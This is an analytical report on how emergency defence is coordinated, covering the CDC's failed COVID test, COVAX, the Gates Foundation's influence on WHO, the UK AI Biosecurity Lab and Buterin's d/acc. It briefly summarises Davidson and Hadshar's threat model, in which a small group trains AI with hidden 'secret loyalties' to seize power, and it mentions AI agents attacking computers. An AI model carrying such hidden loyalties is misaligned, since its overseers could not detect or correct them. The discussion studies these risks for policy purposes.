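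CDC gave the work on its first COVID-19 test to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the health department's Office of Inspector General, reports that on 15 January 2020 the lead scientist told managers the project needed about 20 more people. Most were to come from the influenza division, which made tests every year. About 13 came, some part-time. The lead scientist had to manage the project, take part in every stage and later find out why the test had failed.

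The team also needed artificial viral material to check that the test worked. Outside manufacturers said they could not help for at least two weeks because of existing orders. Another CDC laboratory was already making the test's chemical ingredients and agreed to make the viral material too, although it normally kept the two jobs apart to avoid contamination.

CDC sent out kits in early February, before it had finished its quality checks. Within days, some public laboratories reported that they could not get the kits to work. CDC's internal investigation never established whether contamination or another error caused the problem. Until other laboratories could verify the kit, CDC's own laboratory was the only one in the country that could test patients' samples. A working version followed in late February. If infections had been doubling every three days, as in the example above, they would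 have grown 128-fold during a three-week delay.

Federal rules made it harder for other laboratories to offer their own tests. American hospital laboratories often develop tests for their own patients without federal approval. But on 4 February the government declared an emergency that covered coronavirus tests, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then expected laboratories to obtain an emergency authorisation. It authorised CDC's test that day. On 29 February it let qualified laboratories use tests they had validated themselves while it reviewed their applications. A week later, reporters at *The Atlantic* could confirm tests on fewer than 2,000 people nationwide.

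CDC produced a working test within two months of China publishing the virus's genetic sequence, which was not slow by the agency's past standards. Laboratories used the kits for more than a year. New tests often have faults, but the fault in this one caused a national delay because almost nobody else was both ready and allowed to test patients.

CDC suffered from too little leadership, although the case is usually used to argue against centralisation. The agency had no established process for moving staff and laboratory space to where they were most needed. Colleagues recalled the lead scientist pleading with other parts of the agency for help, and some thought those units had refused because they wanted to keep their own teams together. Someone with authority over the whole agency could have ordered the influenza division to help. The HHS Office of Inspector General also found that oversight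 of the laboratory work weakened when CDC expanded its response to the whole agency, even though the expansion should have brought more senior attention.

### Germany's many laboratories

Germany began with a test from the Charité, a university hospital in Berlin. The World Health Organization (WHO) published the test's protocol on 13 January, two weeks before Germany confirmed its first case. University, hospital and commercial laboratories could use tests they had checked themselves, without waiting for a national agency to supply a kit. They had carried out about 125,000 tests by 8 March, according to figures later collected by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency.

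The gap between the two countries is too large for differences in counting to explain fully. Still, the German figure counts tests while the American one counts people, and the American reporters could find only what states had disclosed. Looser rules were also not the only reason for Germany's speed, since it had a large network of commercial laboratories and health insurance for nearly everyone. More testing does not prove that Germany controlled the virus better, because that also depended on contact tracing, hospital care and how people behaved.

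German laboratories were also less independent than their number suggests. Many started from the same published protocol, so a serious mistake in it could have affected them all. They still had an advantage over the American laboratories because they could modify or replace a bad test without asking a single agency for a new one.

South Korea is a useful example because it had strong central leadership and several suppliers. On 27 January, health officials met about 20 companies and asked them to develop tests, promising quick approval. They authorised the first test on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorised the CDC's. The South Korean government decided what it needed and how accurate the tests had to be, but did not try to make them all itself.

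Opening the market also has risks. In March 2020 the FDA let companies sell coronavirus antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without first getting an emergency authorisation. Many of the tests were inaccurate, and the agency tightened its rules in May. So an emergency authority still has to check other suppliers' tests, preferably against a shared set of samples that it can send out within days.

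### The Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator

The Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator, the world's main attempt to share tests, treatments and vaccines, had no central agency in charge. It began in April 2020, less than three months after WHO declared an international emergency. Usher (2022), in *ACT-A*, lists its members as ten United Nations agencies and global health organisations, the World Bank, Wellcome and the Gates Foundation. Each kept its own board, staff and legal identity.

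The partnership had separate pillars for diagnostics, treatments and vaccines, and a fourth to help countries' health systems use them. The vaccine pillar, COVAX, pooled money to buy doses and allocated them among countries. A council led by Norway and South Africa advised the partnership from September 2020, but could not give orders to the agencies or donor governments.

The partnership started quickly because it used existing organisations, but money came slowly. In June 2020 it was seeking $31.3 billion and had pledges of $3.4 billion, according to *Public health round-up*. Down To Earth's *COVID-19 Solidarity Response Fund, ACT Accelerator face cash crunch* reports that commitments had reached $11 billion by March 2021. WHO's *Access to COVID-19 tools funding commitment tracker* (2022) shows commitments of $18.9 billion by 29 October 2021, $14.3 billion short of the 2020–21 budget. That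 was about 57% of that budget, and much of it came after richer countries had reserved early vaccine supplies.

The partnership had calculated a fair share for each donor country but could not make any of them pay. Devex reported that six countries met or exceeded their shares for 2020–21 and 20 gave nothing towards theirs. Fundraising went worse the next year, when the partnership sought $16.8 billion in grants from governments and was still $10.9 billion short in October 2022, according to Focus 2030's *Which countries contribute their fair share to ACT-A*.

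COVAX nevertheless delivered about 2 billion vaccine doses to 146 countries and averted an estimated 2.7 million deaths, according to *The WHO interim Medical Countermeasures Network for public health emergencies* (Nguyen, Akande and colleagues, 2026). RTI International's independent *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025) found that COVAX had supplied 74% of the doses in low-income countries, but just under 13% of all doses distributed worldwide between December 2020 and November 2023. By the end of 2023, only 36% of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose.

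Some vaccine deliveries were less useful because they came late. An interviewee in *‘I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised’*, a case study of COVAX, said that most people in African countries had already encountered the virus by the time vaccines arrived. Governments could not predict when doses would come, which made vaccination campaigns hard to plan.

Norway and South Africa commissioned an external evaluation of the whole partnership in July 2022. In three months, the consultants conducted more than 100 interviews and collected 71 survey responses. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’* reports their conclusion that working quickly through existing agencies had "compromised accountability and transparency". Almost two-thirds of survey respondents did not want a future partnership to copy the model. They complained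 of weak accountability, too little attention to delivery, and too little involvement of poorer countries and regional bodies. The survey was small and its respondents were close to the work, but they were not simply hostile, since they gave COVAX 7.5 out of 10 for improving poorer countries' access to vaccines.

Norway's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accepted in *Lessons learned from the independent evaluation of the ACT-Accelerator* (2022) that poorer countries should have taken part from the start. Including them could have had practical benefits as well as being fairer, because health ministries knew which districts lacked refrigerators or vaccinators, and the pillar meant to help with such problems was the least successful. RTI International found that some people saw COVAX as "top-down", while COVAX staff said that decisions had to be fast.

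The Pandemic Action Network (2021), an advocacy group, made nearly the opposite complaint, blaming distributed leadership and competition between pillars and agencies. Both criticisms could be right. A health minister in a poor country may have found the partnership remote and closed, while an official inside it may have found nobody with the authority to settle a dispute between agencies.

A stronger central body could have set clearer responsibilities and settled disputes faster, but no plausible umbrella organisation could have stopped rich countries from buying vaccines directly from manufacturers. The external evaluation suggested that a future scheme should concentrate on the poorest countries instead of trying to buy for the whole world. It also suggested having money available on the first day of an emergency, which would probably have helped more than a director with greater formal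 powers but no funds.

WHO set up a successor in 2023, the interim Medical Countermeasures Network. Its secretariat is already in place for the next emergency, but the network is temporary, pending a new international pandemic agreement, and it still cannot bind its partners. During the 2024 mpox emergency, it helped run a scheme in which an independent expert committee reviewed how countries would use scarce vaccines. The scheme allocated 2.3 million doses to 15 countries in seven rounds, and about 1.5 million arrived. Allocations followed published principles and took into account both the risk of spread and each country's readiness. Nguyen and colleagues, nearly all of them WHO staff, describe the scheme as a success but acknowledge that the network has no emergency fund of its own and depends on a few donor governments. It seems that separate organisations can accept a single allocation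 process without accepting a single authority over them, at least for a fairly small supply of vaccine.

### Keeping backup suppliers

The agency leading an emergency response needs the power to move staff, spend money and set priorities, but its laboratory does not need to be the only one developing tests. In the American case, the health department could have kept the CDC in charge of the national testing plan while paying two other laboratories to prepare tests in January.

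Suppose an official test has a 20% chance of failing, and failure causes a three-week delay that costs $500 million a week. The expected loss is $300 million. A backup test with an independent 20% chance of failure reduces that to $60 million, because both would fail only 4% of the time. The backup is worth up to $240 million.

The saving is smaller if both tests use the same ingredient. If there is a 10% chance that the ingredient is bad, and each test's overall chance of failure is still 20%, both fail about 11% of the time and the backup saves about $133 million. A leader should therefore ask where the backup's ingredients come from. It should also have contracts that let it interrupt a manufacturer's other orders. CDC discovered in the middle of an emergency that its possible suppliers were busy.

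The right to use a backup also has to exist before the emergency. A government could approve laboratories in advance and automatically allow them to use their own tests if the official one was not working within a week. The leader could still ban a test for being inaccurate, but would have to publish the results that justified the ban. This would prevent an agency from protecting its own product by delaying everyone else's.

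### When the emergency involves AI

If someone uses AI to design a virus, the emergency is still an outbreak, and all of this applies directly. An attack in which AI agents break into thousands of computers is less like an outbreak. It may spread in minutes, so even a decisive leader could act too late. Hospitals and power companies would need authority to disconnect their own systems immediately, under rules agreed beforehand. A central leader would be more useful over the following days, sending scarce experts to the worst-hit places and working out which systems were safe to reconnect.

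Copying a software repair costs almost nothing, so governments would not have to ration it as they rationed vaccines. But a faulty repair can spread just as easily. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. A company can limit this danger by sending an update to a small share of its customers first, though each hour of testing gives an attacker more time.

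Unlike a biological virus, attackers can read public instructions and change their methods. A leader might have to tell hospitals what to disconnect without announcing which weakness the attackers were using. This secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice a mistake, so several technical teams should see the evidence even if one person gives the order.

Backups may be more important for AI than for disease tests. If every hospital used the same company's model to find and repair software flaws, one government order like the one in June could take it away from all of them. A second model would help only if the hospitals could switch to it quickly and it came from a developer the order did not cover. Staff would also need to practise working without either model, because both might miss the same attack.

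## How influence concentrates in a central body

A coordinating body can become hard to do without even if it gains no new legal powers. Its grantees may stop criticising it, and governments may stop asking anyone else for advice. It may hold secret information that outsiders cannot check, exchange staff with the organisations it oversees, and draw money and talent away from its rivals. The best evidence on how this happens comes from global health, where one foundation is by far the largest private donor.

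### The Kochi memo

In late 2007 Arata Kochi, the head of WHO's malaria programme, wrote to the organisation's director-general, Margaret Chan, about the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized* (McNeil, 2008) reports that he considered the foundation's money crucial but warned of "far-reaching, largely unintended consequences". Kochi wrote that many leading malaria scientists now belonged to a "cartel" in which each one's funding was linked to the others', so each had a reason to protect the others' work. He added that independent reviews of research proposals were getting harder to find.

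Drug companies had largely abandoned malaria, and in the late 1990s the world was spending as little as $84 million a year on malaria research. The foundation then put in about $1.2 billion between 2000 and early 2008, without pushing other donors out. Work on engineered pandemics is in a similar position today, since one funder supplies much of the philanthropic money and most donors ignore the field.

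Independent review can become scarce when one funder is linked to most of a field's work, even if everyone behaves well. Suppose 70 of a field's 100 specialists work on projects linked to one funder. If an agency picks three reviewers at random from the 100, the chance that none has a link is only 2.5%.

Kochi's main example was a treatment called IPTi, in which babies received an older malaria drug, Fansidar, along with their routine vaccinations. In early studies, it reduced malaria cases by about 25%. But each dose protected a baby for only a month, the drug could cause rare but deadly reactions, and resistance to it was growing. When WHO's scientists hesitated to recommend the treatment, Kochi wrote, they met "intense and aggressive opposition" from the foundation and the scientists it backed.

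Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health work, replied that the foundation did not hold scientists captive and encouraged a lot of external review. He said he did not know the details of the IPTi dispute, but that researchers often differed about policy. A spokeswoman for Chan called the memo one department's view and pointed out that WHO's policy committees included people the foundation did not fund. Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, thought Kochi was "dead right", but said scientists feared the foundation's malaria chief, not the foundation itself. Yamada rejected that description of her.

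The memo is one official's testimony. His authority was at stake, and he had lost an earlier post partly because he offended donors. WHO recommended IPTi in 2010 for areas with a lot of malaria and not too much resistance to the drug, but that does not settle the matter either. The evidence may have become good enough, or the pressure may have worked. To tell which, an outsider would need to know who reviewed the evidence, who funded them, and whether the reviewers without links to the foundation agreed with the others.

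### Silence among grantees

A body that funds more people will probably hear less public criticism, even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose half of a field's 100 experts privately think a large project is a mistake. Suppose also that one in five doubters who take the body's money will say so publicly, compared with four in five of the other doubters. If the body funds 20 experts, half of them doubters, the public will hear from 34 critics. If it funds 80, again half of them doubters, the public will hear from 16.

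Researchers can measure this kind of silence by asking about it, since people seem willing to admit to censoring themselves. *The Chilling Effect*, a 2008 study, asked American scientists how they had reacted after members of Congress and a conservative pressure group attacked their federal grants. Over half had removed controversial language from later applications. Many had also reframed their studies or dropped topics, and a few had changed jobs. The proportions would probably be lower among ordinary grantees, because politicians had singled these scientists out.

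Someone the coordinator does not pay could run a similar survey of its grantees every year. It would be a bad sign if many had withheld a criticism, or if their anonymous answers were much harsher than their public statements. In *Navigating uncertainties of death*, an interview study of autopsy methods, many experts praised the Gates Foundation's record, while some worried about its transparency and accountability. It would also be a bad sign if evaluations paid for by the coordinator were consistently more favourable than evaluations paid for by others. That comparison is possible only if others pay for evaluations too. *Global health nonsense*, an essay on the response to COVID-19, argues that independent analysis gets harder to carry out and publish as a field comes to rely on fewer funders.

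A grantee's defence of its funder can also be hard to interpret. McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009), in *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health*, found that 20 organisations received 65% of the $8.95 billion the foundation gave to global health between 1998 and 2007. Recipients of large Gates grants for malaria objected in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* that this finding ignored groups that received money through other grantees. The objection is reasonable, because a large organisation in Geneva may pass much of its grant on to clinics in Africa. The recipients also disclosed that the foundation had funded them. Still, readers could not know how many other recipients disagreed with them but preferred not to write.

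### Becoming the adviser everyone hears

A coordinator can also dominate the advice that governments receive. *The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries* (De Bengy Puyvallée, Storeng and Rushton, 2025) records at least 37 meetings between the foundation and British ministers or the most senior civil servants from 2020 to 2023, including eight with the prime minister. The period included the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, so it may not be typical.

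The foundation also reaches governments indirectly, through think tanks, universities, charities and newspapers that it funds. Focus 2030, the French group that tracked which countries had paid their fair share of the COVID-19 partnership, gets more than 90% of its budget from the foundation, which was itself a member of that partnership. This funding does not make the group's figures wrong, but a minister who hears the same advice from a foundation and from a think tank and a charity that it funds may mistake them for three independent sources.

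De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues argue that as such a network grows, one policy begins to look like a consensus and the alternatives gradually disappear. They could not test this fully, because public records do not show what people said in the meetings or what the grant contracts required. Their study also contains some evidence that access does not bring control. The foundation has spent heavily on persuading rich countries to maintain foreign aid, yet many have made deep cuts since 2023.

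Meeting records would show whether ministers see a coordinator much more often than they see its critics. A more demanding test would be to list every expert that officials relied on for a few important government decisions and find out who funds each expert. If the coordinator funds most of them, the government has in effect a single adviser. It would also be worrying if options that outside experts favoured never reached ministers.

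### Secrets, staff and rivals

A body that collects warnings of attacks has to keep some of them secret, which makes its claims about them difficult to check. Suppose it announces that warnings have doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 a year and asks for a larger budget. Only someone who could see the reports would know whether the threat had grown or the number of firms reporting had risen from 20 to 40, with each still sending 50 warnings a year.

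The body would show signs of trouble if reviewers with security clearances could not reproduce its claims, or if it kept old files closed after the danger had passed. Releasing secrets selectively, for instance just before a vote on its budget, would be worse. Some secrecy has nothing to do with security. A decision to favour one disease over another rarely needs protecting from an enemy, yet *Epidemiological accountability* describes complaints that a very small number of people choose foundations' priorities in private.

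Movement of staff is easier to see but harder to judge. Sally Stansfield, one of the Gates Foundation's first employees, later ran a WHO programme that the foundation funded. According to Global Policy Forum, she nevertheless asked publicly what controls there would be if the foundation got things wrong. There are few experts in AI and biology, so anyone who understands the subject has probably worked for, or will be tempted to join, one of a few organisations. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* gives the example of Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who worked on a study of whether AI models help novices with biological tasks and has been at OpenAI since June 2026.

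A list of such moves cannot show undue influence. Comparing officials who later joined a company with colleagues who stayed would give better evidence. If those who left had been more lenient towards that company in their last year, the prospect of a job may have affected their decisions. Roles held at the same time are a more direct concern than past ones. De Bengy Puyvallée and colleagues found that the head of the foundation's Berlin office sat on the board of a German charity that got more than a quarter of its budget from the foundation.

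Rivals can lose influence without anyone attacking them. In 2007 the Gates Foundation gave $105 million to create the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. The institute's work included judging which treatments are effective and ranking countries' health systems, tasks that WHO regarded as its own. McNeil reports that some scientists privately accused the foundation of "creating its own W.H.O."

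The institute's director, Christopher Murray, who had worked at WHO, defended it by arguing that member countries put pressure on WHO but could not pressure an independent institute. He had a point, because a government that dislikes its ranking has much less influence over a university. A new competitor can therefore be a check on a central body, even when a powerful donor pays for it. The warning sign is a fall, after a large grant, in the number of organisations that could repeat an important analysis without the donor's money. If that happens because other funders have moved on or one institute has hired all the best analysts, the field has lost a check.

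### Donors and WHO's priorities

Kochi's complaint concerned one disease, but a later study in *BMJ Global Health* examined all 640 grants, worth $5.5 billion, that the foundation made to WHO between 2000 and 2024. The figures below come from BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants* and CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*.

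| Purpose | Grants to WHO, 2000–2024 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Polio | $3.2 billion | Almost 60% |
| Mosquito-borne diseases, mostly malaria | $297 million | 5.4% |
| Sexually transmitted infections, mostly HIV | $240 million | 4.4% |
| Strengthening health systems | $37 million | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $12 million | 0.2% |

A donor's share of the whole budget can be a poor guide to its influence over a particular programme. The foundation provided 9.5% of WHO's total revenue from 2010 to 2023, but 56.5% of its money for polio eradication in 2022 and 2023. About 90% of WHO's income now comes from voluntary contributions, and donors decide in advance what roughly 90% of that is for. This leaves WHO free to allocate about 19% of its income, only about twice the foundation's share.

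The study shows where the money went, but not what WHO would have done without it. In 1988, long before the foundation existed, WHO's member states adopted the goal of eradicating polio. The foundation may have kept polio a top priority when governments would otherwise have moved on. Lawrence Gostin, an expert on global health law at Georgetown University, told Undark (2025) that the foundation's wealth tends to let it set the agenda for much of WHO's work, and that some advocates consider this undemocratic.

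The foundation told CIDRAP that governments should fund and lead WHO, and that it hoped its own share of the funding would shrink. WHO replied that the partnership had saved millions of lives, and that work on one disease can strengthen health systems more widely. According to the study, member states bear much of the blame. Their compulsory contributions made up 75% of WHO's revenue in the early 1970s, and for four decades they have failed to raise these contributions in line with WHO's needs.

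If an umbrella organisation for defensive work had a large fortune of its own, its members might become as dependent on it as the malaria scientists were on the foundation. If it had to ask for money project by project, its donors could shape its priorities, as they have shaped WHO's, even though its charter described it as independent.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab that will use advanced AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will be an independent non-profit and will work with the public agencies responsible for human health, animal health and defence research. The lab could become the place where those agencies go for advice on AI and biology, even though it is not an umbrella organisation.

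| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| British government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access through Rosalind Biodefense |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration, and possibly access to its models |
| Basecamp Research | Access to its AI models for biology, and expertise |

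Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share is not cash. The lab could therefore still pay its staff and rent if either company withdrew, as long as the public money lasted. The announcement did not specify how long that money would last, and it invited philanthropists to add to it.

Credits can still affect what the lab does. Suppose it needs to analyse a large set of wastewater data. A sponsor's model would use £500,000 of credits, while a model that anyone can download would do the job equally well for £100,000 in cash. The lab would save cash by using the sponsor's model, even though it is more expensive. After a few years, the lab's software, and perhaps that of the health agencies it works with, might depend on that model, and the sponsor could then start charging for it.

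The conflict of interest will be greater if the lab has to judge AI companies. The lab is meant to research biological risks that advances in AI make possible, and it might find that a sponsor's model is dangerous. It will also help the medicines regulator prepare for drugs designed with AI, and the sponsors' customers may be developing such drugs. The lab could avoid some of the conflict by leaving tests of the sponsors' models to the AI Security Institute, although that institute also relies on the companies for access.

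Anthropic and the government already have personal links. Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's work on international affairs, was previously the prime minister's AI adviser, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). He praised the government's foresight when it announced the lab. Nothing in the announcement suggests that he influenced the terms, and his experience may make the partnership work better. But the public would trust the arrangement more easily if the government published the contracts.

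A scientific advisory committee with members from academia, industry and charities will support the lab. The government has not said who will appoint the members or whether they can overrule anyone. Excluding company employees would not be enough to make the committee independent. In September, the United Nations acknowledged conflicts of interest on its AI panel after a journalist found the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, according to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026).

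The government appears not to have named a director or committee members by early December, six weeks after the announcement. That is not yet a bad sign, since a similar venture also took time to staff. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to the Frontier AI Taskforce and took 11 weeks after launching it to name an advisory board and a research director, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Industry and national security heavyweights to power UK's Frontier AI Taskforce*. At the same pace, the lab would name its leaders in the second week of January 2027.

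The argument for involving the companies is that defenders need to know what the most capable models can do. An attacker may have one, so a lab that used only older models could underestimate the danger. Ordinary versions refuse many questions about dangerous biology, so researchers need special access that only the developers can give. The companies also know how people have tried to misuse their models. Britain had a precedent in the Frontier AI Taskforce, which relied on similar promises of access from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

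The case for these particular companies' help is strong for studying threats from the newest models, but weaker for much of the lab's other work. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that the best downloadable models were just over four months behind the leading closed ones in September. That delay would matter a lot to someone trying to anticipate a new kind of misuse, but much less to someone improving wastewater analysis over five years. Hindustan Times reports that in biology a fairly small model trained on specialised data can do advanced design work, so Basecamp's models may be more useful than a general chatbot for some projects.

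### Davidson and Hadshar on a single AGI project

Developing the most advanced AI in one place would be a more extreme form of centralisation. In an essay for the EA Forum, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar consider what would happen if the West had only one project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The American government would have to merge the existing projects or shut down all but the leader. Their best guess is that a single project would be "probably net bad", because it would concentrate power.

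They describe three ways a single Western AI project would concentrate influence. The project would have no Western competitors, so it would control more resources, and fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. The rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, because competition pushes companies to sell their best products widely and cheaply. And the project would be closer to the government, since a president can give much more attention to one project than to five.

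Davidson and Hadshar think that, at worst, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently. The group might train the AI to have "secret loyalties", hidden biases towards the group's interests that few outsiders would be able to find. Good rules could reduce the danger, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But a monopoly would sell widely only as long as the policy lasted, whereas a company with competitors has to do so to stay in business. Davidson and Hadshar have seen no plan that would reliably stop a project from ignoring such rules once it was powerful enough.

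They also think the benefits would be smaller than they seem. A single project would end the race between Western companies, which tempts them to neglect safety, but regulation could also slow that race. China might respond by speeding up its work and trying harder to steal the project's models. The single project could probably afford better security, but it would also be a more attractive target, and the government could instead help several projects protect themselves.

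Davidson and Hadshar are very unsure of their conclusion. It might not hold if only a single project could be made secure enough, if regulation failed to restrain several, if China lacked the computing power to respond, or if someone designed better limits on a single project than any they have seen. It also depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%, and a reader who thought it much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for a slower race. They add that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement probably matters more than the number of projects.

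A body that coordinates defence but builds no frontier model would lack the source of power they argue is most dangerous. The table shows how much of the rest of their argument applies to such a body.

| Concern about a single AGI project | Application to a defence coordinator |
|---|---|
| It has no competitors | Partly applies: other funders and laboratories would remain, though some might leave the field |
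| Few outsiders can expose wrongdoing | Applies strongly if most experts take its money or only its staff can see the evidence |
| Other people lose access to advanced AI | Applies only if the coordinator decides who gets trusted access |
| It is too close to one government | Applies to a national body, and less to one that answers to several governments |
| A small group could seize power with its AI | Mostly does not apply, although it might recommend a compromised model to thousands of hospitals |

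A coordinator would also be easier to hold to its rules than the project would be. Governments could cut its budget, members could leave, and it would have no superior AI to resist them with. These checks would weaken as it took on more tasks, because few members could realistically leave a body that held the secret warnings and controlled most of the grants and access to the best models.

A reader replied to Davidson and Hadshar that a single project would probably be managed less well than the best of several competitors. The same doubt applies to any central body. If there is only one coordinator, its managers may be mediocre, and nobody will have another coordinator to compare it with.

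Davidson and Hadshar accept some central bodies. They suggest that, if several projects continue, each should need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Such a body would have a great deal of power over developers. Their argument is therefore a reason to keep an umbrella organisation out of AI development and to be careful about giving it several important tasks at once, but not a reason to reject one altogether.

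### Power in a fragmented field

The strength of these objections depends on who would hold the power otherwise. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that if a few projects would become dominant anyway, merging them would add less to the concentration. The same is true of defensive work, where some companies have already gained influence without an umbrella organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic choose which defenders get their most capable models. Google DeepMind has its own programme with more than 15 partnerships, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*.

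Some biologists have begun to object. After Anthropic published its five cases of suspected misuse, a researcher told *Science* that such companies could decide whether a line of research was too dangerous and "just shut it down". The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson is less sympathetic to this objection. He argues in *Anthropic Park 2* that academics have themselves supported very dangerous experiments. He adds that the users in these cases hid their identities and tried to get round the safeguards, which honest researchers have little reason to do. Neither position settles who should hear an appeal if a company makes a mistake.

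An umbrella organisation could give defenders more bargaining power. A small laboratory that loses access to a model can only complain, but a body representing 200 laboratories could threaten to take all of them to a competitor. It could also insist on the same terms for a university in Nairobi as for one in Boston. But a company that wanted to influence the field would need to win over one organisation instead of 200.

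Competition between the companies offers some protection, and the British lab can turn to at least three of them, but they also share interests. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry hold their views on safety sincerely. He also thinks that cheaper downloadable models threaten the companies' business, which gives them a commercial reason to favour strict rules. Three sponsors could agree that such models were too dangerous for the lab to use, and they could be partly right, but all three would also benefit commercially if the lab avoided those models.

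Downloadable models limit the companies' power because no developer can withdraw a copy that a laboratory already has. But many of the best models are Chinese, and a biodefence laboratory that works with the Ministry of Defence may be unwilling to rely on them.

A central body would therefore change the balance of power most in grants and scientific advice, where many funders and experts can still disagree with one another, and least in decisions about access to models, which a few companies already control.

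## How loose networks coordinate without a centre

People who distrust a powerful central body still need some way to divide up defensive work, pay for it and catch those who neglect it. In a loose network, the members have to do all of this by agreement. Some networks have done so for centuries, while others have produced little besides statements.

### Buterin's case for dispersed defence

Vitalik Buterin's d/acc is probably the best-known plan for building defences without a centre. The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and to favour those that spread power rather than concentrate it.

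*d/acc* illustrates loose coordination with an imagined outbreak in 2042. Wastewater monitoring helps give early warning of new diseases. People's pocket air testers download an update to recognise the new virus. Any modern medical facility will soon be able to make a vaccine from open instructions, but most people rely on air filters that are already running. The outbreak ends because about 60% of people put on a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected.

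Whether this would work depends on how contagious the virus is. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, air filters prevent 40% of infections, and 60% of people cut their remaining transmission by 60%. Each infected person then infects 0.96 others, so the outbreak shrinks. If each infected person would normally infect 5 others, the same precautions reduce that to 1.92, so the outbreak keeps growing.

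Buterin favours secure computer chips and formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its designers intended. He also favours zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. With these proofs, owners of air testers could add readings to a public map with less risk of exposing where they had been.

Buterin objects to central gatekeepers mainly because the centre can itself be the source of the danger. He gives three examples from COVID-19: government-funded research may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory measures caused a political backlash. The first example is weak because nobody has established how the pandemic began. The second is better because health officials in many countries sought advice from the same organisation. Buterin also thinks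 militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and expects governments to exempt their forces from any safety rules they pass.

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, doubts that "defensive" is a clear enough idea to build on. "Defensive of who, from what?" he asked Big Think. Big Think points out that governments can present surveillance and censorship as defence, and that when a distributed system breaks, it may be unclear who should repair it or pay for its upkeep. In the 2042 story, somebody has to write the update for the air testers, and a faulty update could make them report unsafe air as safe to millions of people.

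### Paying for dispersed projects

A team that gives away vaccine instructions or security software cannot easily charge the people who benefit. One of Buterin's answers is quadratic funding, in which a donor provides a pool of money to top up small gifts. If a project receives gifts of c1, c2 and so on, its total funding should be

(√c1 + √c2 + … + √cn)²

A project with 100 supporters who give $1 each should get $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the pool. A project with one supporter who gives $100 gets only that $100. The pool is usually too small to pay the full amounts, so the organisers scale them down, but projects with many supporters still do best.

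Buterin accepts the common criticism that this becomes a popularity contest. Teams spend time campaigning, and software that works in the background gets nothing. Cheating is also easy, because someone who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts would qualify for the full $9,900. The organisers therefore need a way to check that each supporter is a different person.

Retroactive funding pays for projects after they have proved useful. In one version, a small group of expert voters decides who gets the money. This makes popularity matter less, but it gives an advantage to people who know the voters.

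Jurors answer narrower questions in deep funding, Buterin's most recent proposal. People are bad at judging absolute value. In a well-known study, participants offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Jurors in deep funding instead judge which of two projects contributed more to a third, and by how much. They answer a small random sample of these questions, competing AI models answer the rest, and the models that best match the jurors get the most weight in the result.

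Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to reward a hospital's outbreak alarm. Jurors credit 40% of the alarm's success to a detection program, and half of that program's success to free software that one volunteer maintains. The volunteer gets $20,000, although few hospital managers would have heard of the software.

All three methods involve more people in funding decisions, but they don't necessarily bring in more donors. If one donor supplies all the money, that donor's collapse would hurt every project, as happened to the regranters of the FTX Future Fund. The methods also work better for projects that people can discuss in public. A team repairing a secret weakness in a hospital's computers, for example, cannot describe it to win votes.

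### When voluntary effort is too slow

Buterin found one objection to d/acc especially compelling. Critics who worry about AI safety said the plan might work if the world had 50 years to prepare, but that AI more capable than people could arrive within a few years. In that case, they argued, governments must slow down dangerous technology as well as speed up defences.

Buterin's first response is legal liability. People who use, deploy or develop an AI system would have to pay for the harm it caused, as would the owners of any equipment it hijacked. That would give a laboratory or a power company a strong reason to secure its machines. Liability can work without a central planner, though it requires courts, and Buterin concedes that it would not restrain militaries. It is also weak against the largest disasters, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

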